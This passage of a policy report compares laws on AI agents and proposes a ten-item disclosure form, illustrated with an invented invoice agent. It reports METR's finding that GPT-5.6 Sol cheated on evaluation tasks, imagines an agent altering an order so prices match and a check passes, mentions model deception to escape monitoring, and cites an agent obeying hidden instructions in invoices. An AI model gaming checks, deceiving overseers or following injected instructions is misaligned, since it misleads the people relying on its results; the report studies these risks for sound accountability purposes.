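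#### The case for keeping the existing categories

There is a good argument against special rules for agents. Nannini and colleagues criticize the Act, but they describe its silence on agents as deliberate, since a law that regulates what systems do doesn't need to be revised each time their design changes. A job applicant who suffers discrimination has the same complaint whether an agent or an old CV-sorting program caused it. A legal definition of "agent" would also invite disputes over which products it covers, and the Commission notes that people use the term inconsistently.

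This argument is persuasive about who the law should cover, but a vendor still wouldn't know from it how to comply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and is preparing separate guidelines on dividing responsibilities along the supply chain. Nannini and colleagues also cite a report in which the Future Society, a nonprofit, predicts that the technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Better standards and guidance could fix much of this without a new category, and creating the category alone would still leave the vendor unsure which fields to log.

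### California, New York and Singapore

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that develop *frontier models*, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. With each new model, they must publish a report covering its intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage.

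SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Discrimination by a recruitment agent would not qualify. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring might qualify, but only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so SB 53 covers some activity that EU law may not cover because of its exclusion for testing.

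New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law. Both apply to large developers of frontier models, but the RAISE Act gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026 by the Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises organisations that deploy agents, whether they built or bought them. It recommends that they limit an agent's tools and access to data, decide which actions need a person's approval, test the agent before use and monitor it afterwards. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain responsible for their agents' actions under other laws.

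| | Does it bind? | Does it reach operators? | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, but the high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes, mainly for high-risk uses | Normally 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No, only developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | No, only large developers of frontier models | 72 hours |
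| Singapore's framework | No | Yes, as guidance | None |

If the wholesaler were in New York and its agent unfairly rejected older applicants, the RAISE Act would not require it to log or report anything, though discrimination law would still apply. In Singapore, it would have detailed advice on preventing and detecting the fault, but would face no penalty under the framework for ignoring that advice.

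## What should a disclosure of capabilities and limitations contain?

Where the law doesn't require a vendor to describe its agent, a buyer depends on what the vendor chooses to publish. Vendors publish a lot about what their agents can do but much less about how those agents fail.

### What developers publish now

For their index of 30 prominent agents, Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 facts about each one, such as its price, tools and memory. Eight of the 45 concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing, the risks the developer evaluated, the results, outside testing, benchmarks, rewards for reporting security flaws, and known incidents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%). The share was 66% for agents that businesses configure themselves, 60% for agents that operate a web browser, and 44% for chat products.

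The total slightly overstates how much information is missing, because it counts 22 agents with no known incidents as missing information, and some may have had no incidents to report. Without the incidents field, the share of missing information is still about 54%.

Entries that aren't empty may also contain little, and average 14 words across the whole index. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page notes that only 4 of the 13 agents with the most autonomy had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. But four of those fields, including the one for test results, refer to the system card for the model Claude Opus 4.5. An operator would still have to find out whether those tests used Claude Code's own harness and permissions.

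Nearly all the agents are built on three model families, so a good account of one model's weaknesses would help customers of many agents. But it couldn't cover the tools and permissions each vendor adds, and Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone may give buyers and regulators "false assurance."

The researchers used language models to suggest 95 candidate agents, then selected those that met criteria for autonomy, public interest and availability. Seven experts filled in the entries from public documents and demonstrations, without testing the agents, and at least one other person reviewed each entry. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes, but only 23% replied, and the companies behind four agents made substantive comments.

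The index therefore measures disclosure, not safety. A company may have tested its agent thoroughly without publishing the results, or may have published them in a language other than English or Mandarin. The index also leaves out specialised agents and those that companies use only internally, so it would not include the wholesaler's agent. Its figures are as of 31 December 2025. The researchers accept corrections, but a developer may have published more since then.

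### Existing templates

Nian and colleagues propose an *Auditability Card*, a six-question form for anyone who releases an agent or the software to build one. As an example, they completed it for Aegis, their program that checks tool calls before they run.

| Question | Answer for Aegis |
|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Tool calls, with their arguments, output, time and the policy decision |
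| Which phases of a run do the records cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls, but not delegation between agents |
| Which rules can a program check? | Rules that the operator configures |
| Who or what can the records show to be responsible? | The component that made the call, but only part of the chain behind it |
| What protects the records from changes? | A hash chain and digital signatures |
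| What happens if logs are missing? | Aegis has no way to recover them, so an auditor needs other evidence |

The last answer is the most useful here because it gives a customer a reason to keep separate records, such as a mail server's logs. But the card covers only the evidence an agent leaves, so an agent with excellent answers to all six questions could still get half its invoices wrong.

The index's own records cover more of the product. The entry for Claude Code lists what the agent can read and change, which actions need approval and how a user can stop it. It also places the agent on a five-level scale of autonomy, which runs from the user directing the work, with the agent helping on request, to the user only being able to watch. Claude Code spans the first four levels, depending on its settings, so a disclosure should explain what each setting allows instead of giving a single level.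 None of the 45 fields covers how long logs are kept or how customers learn about changes.

Neither template assigns record-keeping to anyone. Guidance that followed an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides it up. The company that builds an agent should provide software that logs inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, along with a display where users can check what the agent did. The company that deploys it should adapt the logging to its own use, protect the logs and monitor them. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their records consistent.

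This division is sensible because a vendor can't know that a particular wholesaler needs to keep its approvals of price increases for two years, and the wholesaler can't recover a field that the software never captured. A disclosure should therefore list what the software can log and, separately, what the operator has switched on.

### Ten items and who needs them

A disclosure is useful if it helps someone make a decision. The table pairs each item with a decision and divides the details among three groups of readers. Operators should get the public column and their own, and auditors should get all three. Article 13 of the EU AI Act already requires several of these items for high-risk systems.

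| Item | Decision it serves | Public | Operators | Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version and parts | Does this test or warning apply to our agent? | Versions of the agent and model | Versions of the harness and tools, and who runs each | Prompts and harness code |
| Permissions | How much damage could it do? | Kinds of action it can take | Every tool, account and limit | The code that enforces the limits |
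| Degree of autonomy | How many people do we need to supervise it? | Kinds of action that need approval | Exact thresholds and how to change them | Records of approvals |
| Tested tasks and conditions | Do the tests resemble our work? | Type and number of tasks, harness and scoring rules | Sample cases | All cases and transcripts |
| Success rates | Is it reliable enough? | Rates with their uncertainty, for each main type of task | Rates for narrower types of task | Individual scores |
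| Known failures | Which checks should we add? | Kinds of failure and how common they are | Conditions that cause them, and temporary fixes | Incident files |
| Logs | Could we settle a dispute? | What the system records and for how long | Every field, and how to export it | The logs themselves |
| How to stop it | Who acts in an emergency? | What a stop does and what it leaves running | Exact steps and a contact | Results of stop tests |
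| What nobody can explain | Which decisions need a separate check? | Kinds of decision without a known cause | Whether the reasoning text is raw or summarised | Evidence behind any explanation offered |
| Changes | When should we test again? | A dated list of changes | Advance notice | Test results before and after |

The public column has to contain enough information for someone to choose a product, because a business comparing agents isn't yet a customer of any of them. It also serves people who never chose the agent, such as a supplier who wants to know whether software rejected an invoice. Auditors need the raw material because they check the statements in the other columns.

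If the wholesaler builds its own agent on a rented model, only the wholesaler can write most of the disclosure. The model's developer can supply the model's version, its known weaknesses and notice of changes, but it has not seen tests of the wholesaler's email tool.

The item on what nobody can explain is the easiest to leave vague. A useful entry would state that the vendor can measure how often the agent accepts a wrong price but can't determine why it accepted a particular one, and that the agent's reasoning text is a summary that may leave out the cause. The wholesaler would then know to use ordinary software to compare prices instead of relying on the agent's explanation. A general warning that "AI may sometimes behave unexpectedly" wouldn't help the wholesaler make that decision.

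### How test conditions change the result

METR's measurements of AI models show how much a result depends on the conditions behind it. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a person would need for the task. A 50% time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that a time horizon is not how long the model can run continuously.

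The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's 50% time horizon on METR's original set of tasks is 4 hours 49 minutes, while its 80% time horizon is 27 minutes. An advertiser could truthfully quote the longer figure, but a customer who needs the agent to succeed four times out of five should plan around the shorter one.

Most businesses need more than 80%. METR fits a logistic curve to its results, in which the chance of success *p* on a task of length *t* is

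p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* at 289 minutes, a success rate of 80% at 27 minutes gives a β of about 0.58. The same curve then puts the 90% time horizon at about 7 minutes. This is a rough estimate, because it depends on the shape of the curve and ignores the uncertainty in both measurements. Newer models manage longer tasks, but a customer still can't work out the 90% figure for any of them from the 50% figure alone.

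The scoring rules can matter even more. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR usually gives a model more than 100 programming tasks and counts an attempt as a failure if it breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Scored this way, GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). When METR (2026) discarded the attempts to cheat, the estimate rose to 71 hours. This removed all the data for several informative long tasks, so the interval widened to 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

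A vendor that tested an invoice agent would face the same choice. Suppose the agent finds a €1,240 invoice for a €1,140 order and changes the order to match. A scoring program that checks only whether the two prices match would count this as a success. If the disclosure gave the success rate without the scoring rule, the wholesaler couldn't tell whether the agent had been resolving price differences or hiding them.

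METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an older OpenAI model, is a good example of how to state an uncertain result. METR's best estimate of the model's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. From that range, readers can see that another model with an estimate of three hours isn't necessarily better.

### A sample disclosure

In this invented example, a vendor sells an invoice agent to wholesalers and has tested it on 1,000 old invoices. The public part of the vendor's disclosure could fit on a page.

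| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Version and parts | Invoice agent 2.3. It uses a closed model, and we will keep the same version of that model until 30 April 2027. We run the harness. |
| Permissions | The agent reads invoices and orders and emails suppliers already on file. It cannot change orders or make payments. |
| Degree of autonomy | It sends questions to suppliers without approval. A person must approve any email that accepts a higher price. |
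| Tested tasks and conditions | We ran 1,000 past invoices from 12 wholesalers once each, in English and German, using the standard harness and prompt. We scored the action the agent proposed, before any approval. Breaking a rule counted as a failure. |
| Success rates | The agent handled 970 of 1,000 invoices correctly (97%, with a 95% interval of about 96 to 98%). It was correct on 890 of 900 invoices whose price matched the order (99%) and 80 of 100 whose price did not (80%, interval 71 to 87%). |
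| Known failures | It sometimes mistakes an overcharge for a delivery fee. In a separate test, it followed hidden instructions in 6 of 200 invoices. |
| Logs | We keep inputs, tool calls, results and approvals for 12 months. We keep only a summary of the model's reasoning. |
| How to stop it | The pause button prevents new actions within one minute. It does not recall emails or cancel the agent's mailbox password. |
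| What nobody can explain | We can't determine why the model queries one wrong price and accepts another. |
| Changes | We give 30 days' notice of a new model or prompt and publish its results on the same 1,000 invoices. We announce urgent security fixes on the day we make them. |

The interval around 97% comes from a standard approximation. If *p* is the share of correct results and *n* is the number of invoices, the 95% interval is

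p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 0.97 and 1,000, the second term is about 0.011, which gives a range of roughly 96 to 98%. A test on 100 invoices with 97 correct would also have a success rate of 97%, but the interval would stretch from about 91 to 99%. (With so few failures, the simple formula is inaccurate, so this range comes from a better approximation.)

The interval accounts for chance in choosing the invoices, but not for differences between the test and the buyer's own work. A wholesaler in Poland would learn almost nothing from the test about how the agent handles invoices in Polish. Invoices from the same supplier also tend to resemble one another, so 1,000 invoices from 12 wholesalers give the vendor less information than 1,000 unrelated ones would.

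The breakdown by type of invoice is the most useful part of this disclosure. One in ten of the test invoices had a price that didn't match the order. If three in ten of the wholesaler's invoices are like that, the agent would get about 93% right:

0.7 × 0.989 + 0.3 × 0.80 ≈ 0.93

At 1,000 invoices a month, that means about 68 mistakes instead of 30. The approval step should catch some of them, but the disclosure gives no error rate for the agent and its human approvers together, so the wholesaler would have to measure it.

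The vendor also scored whole invoices instead of single steps. A rate per step can sound much better than the result it leads to. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, a task has 50 steps, and every step has to be right, the chance of completing the task is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

or about 61%. To complete 97% of such tasks, the agent would have to get about 99.94% of its steps right. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never repairs one. An agent that checks its work can do better, so the vendor should measure complete tasks instead of multiplying.

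### Would attackers benefit?

A published list of weaknesses can help people exploit them. Staufer and colleagues judged that the benefits of their index outweighed this risk, partly because they used only public information and revealed no new security flaws. A vendor can't rely on the same reasoning when it discloses a flaw that only it knows about.

Disclosing different details to different readers solves much of this problem. The public needs to know that the sample agent followed hidden instructions in 6 of 200 tests, but not how those instructions were worded. If the wholesaler lets its agent accept increases of less than €50 without approval, publishing that threshold would encourage suppliers to overcharge by €49, so it should be disclosed only to operators and auditors.

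Asking operators to keep a flaw secret offers little protection if the vendor has thousands of them, and an attacker could become a customer. For a serious flaw, the vendor should immediately tell operators how to limit the danger, but withhold the technical details until it has fixed it.

### What is a legitimate trade secret?

A competitor could copy a vendor's prompt or harness code, so vendors have a good case for showing these only to auditors. A competitor probably couldn't copy an agent from its success rate, its stop procedure or the number of months it keeps logs. A vendor may still want to hide a poor success rate because it would lose sales, but buyers need the figure to decide whether to buy.

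Confidential access can let an outsider check facts that the vendor won't publish, though it makes the outsider somewhat less independent. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the resulting post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, where readers could take it into account. An operator's disclosure that cites an outside test should likewise state who paid for the test, what the tester could see and who approved the text.

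### Can a vendor fill in the form and reveal nothing?

Good evidence supports this objection. Of the 30 agents in the index, 25 had documents claiming compliance with a standard, such as one for information security, but only 5 had published results from internal safety tests. HubSpot, for example, reported that a security firm had tested its Breeze agents for weaknesses, but published neither the method nor the results. Staufer and colleagues describe the wider pattern as a weak form of "safety washing", in which companies publish general principles but share evidence selectively.

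Nian and colleagues reply that a short card forces a company to give a clear answer, even if the answer is bad. That is too optimistic, since "we record all important actions" looks like an answer to their first question. The form has to require details that are hard to fake with general language: the number of tests, the number of failures, the version tested and the records that support each claim. A figure such as "970 of 1,000" may still be false, but an auditor can check it against the logs.

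A better disclosure form won't help if vendors ignore it. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting may be insufficient and that governments may need to require disclosure in a standard format. Large customers could push vendors to disclose sooner by refusing to buy an agent without a completed form. A small wholesaler has less power over vendors, but it would benefit if they made the completed forms public.

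### Does a disclosure go out of date too quickly?

The index's entry for Claude Code describes an agent that needs the user's explicit approval to edit files or run commands. Auto mode became the default on some plans in August 2026, so someone who relied on this entry after that could expect an approval prompt that never appeared.

Some items are easy to keep current. Nian and colleagues suggest that the software used to build agents should fill in part of the card automatically from its settings. The same approach would work for versions, permissions, approval rules and log retention. If an engineer gave the invoice agent access to payments, its disclosure would change the same day.

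Software can't update a success rate this way, because someone has to run the tests again. The sample vendor has already worked out the right action for each of its 1,000 invoices, so it can reuse them for every new version and score most of the results with a program. It would have to add new invoices from time to time, or it could improve the agent only on the old ones. If the vendor changes the prompt every week and runs the full test once a month, the disclosure should show which version achieved the 97% success rate and list every change since. The wholesaler can then decide whether to test the agent on its own invoices before relying on that figure.
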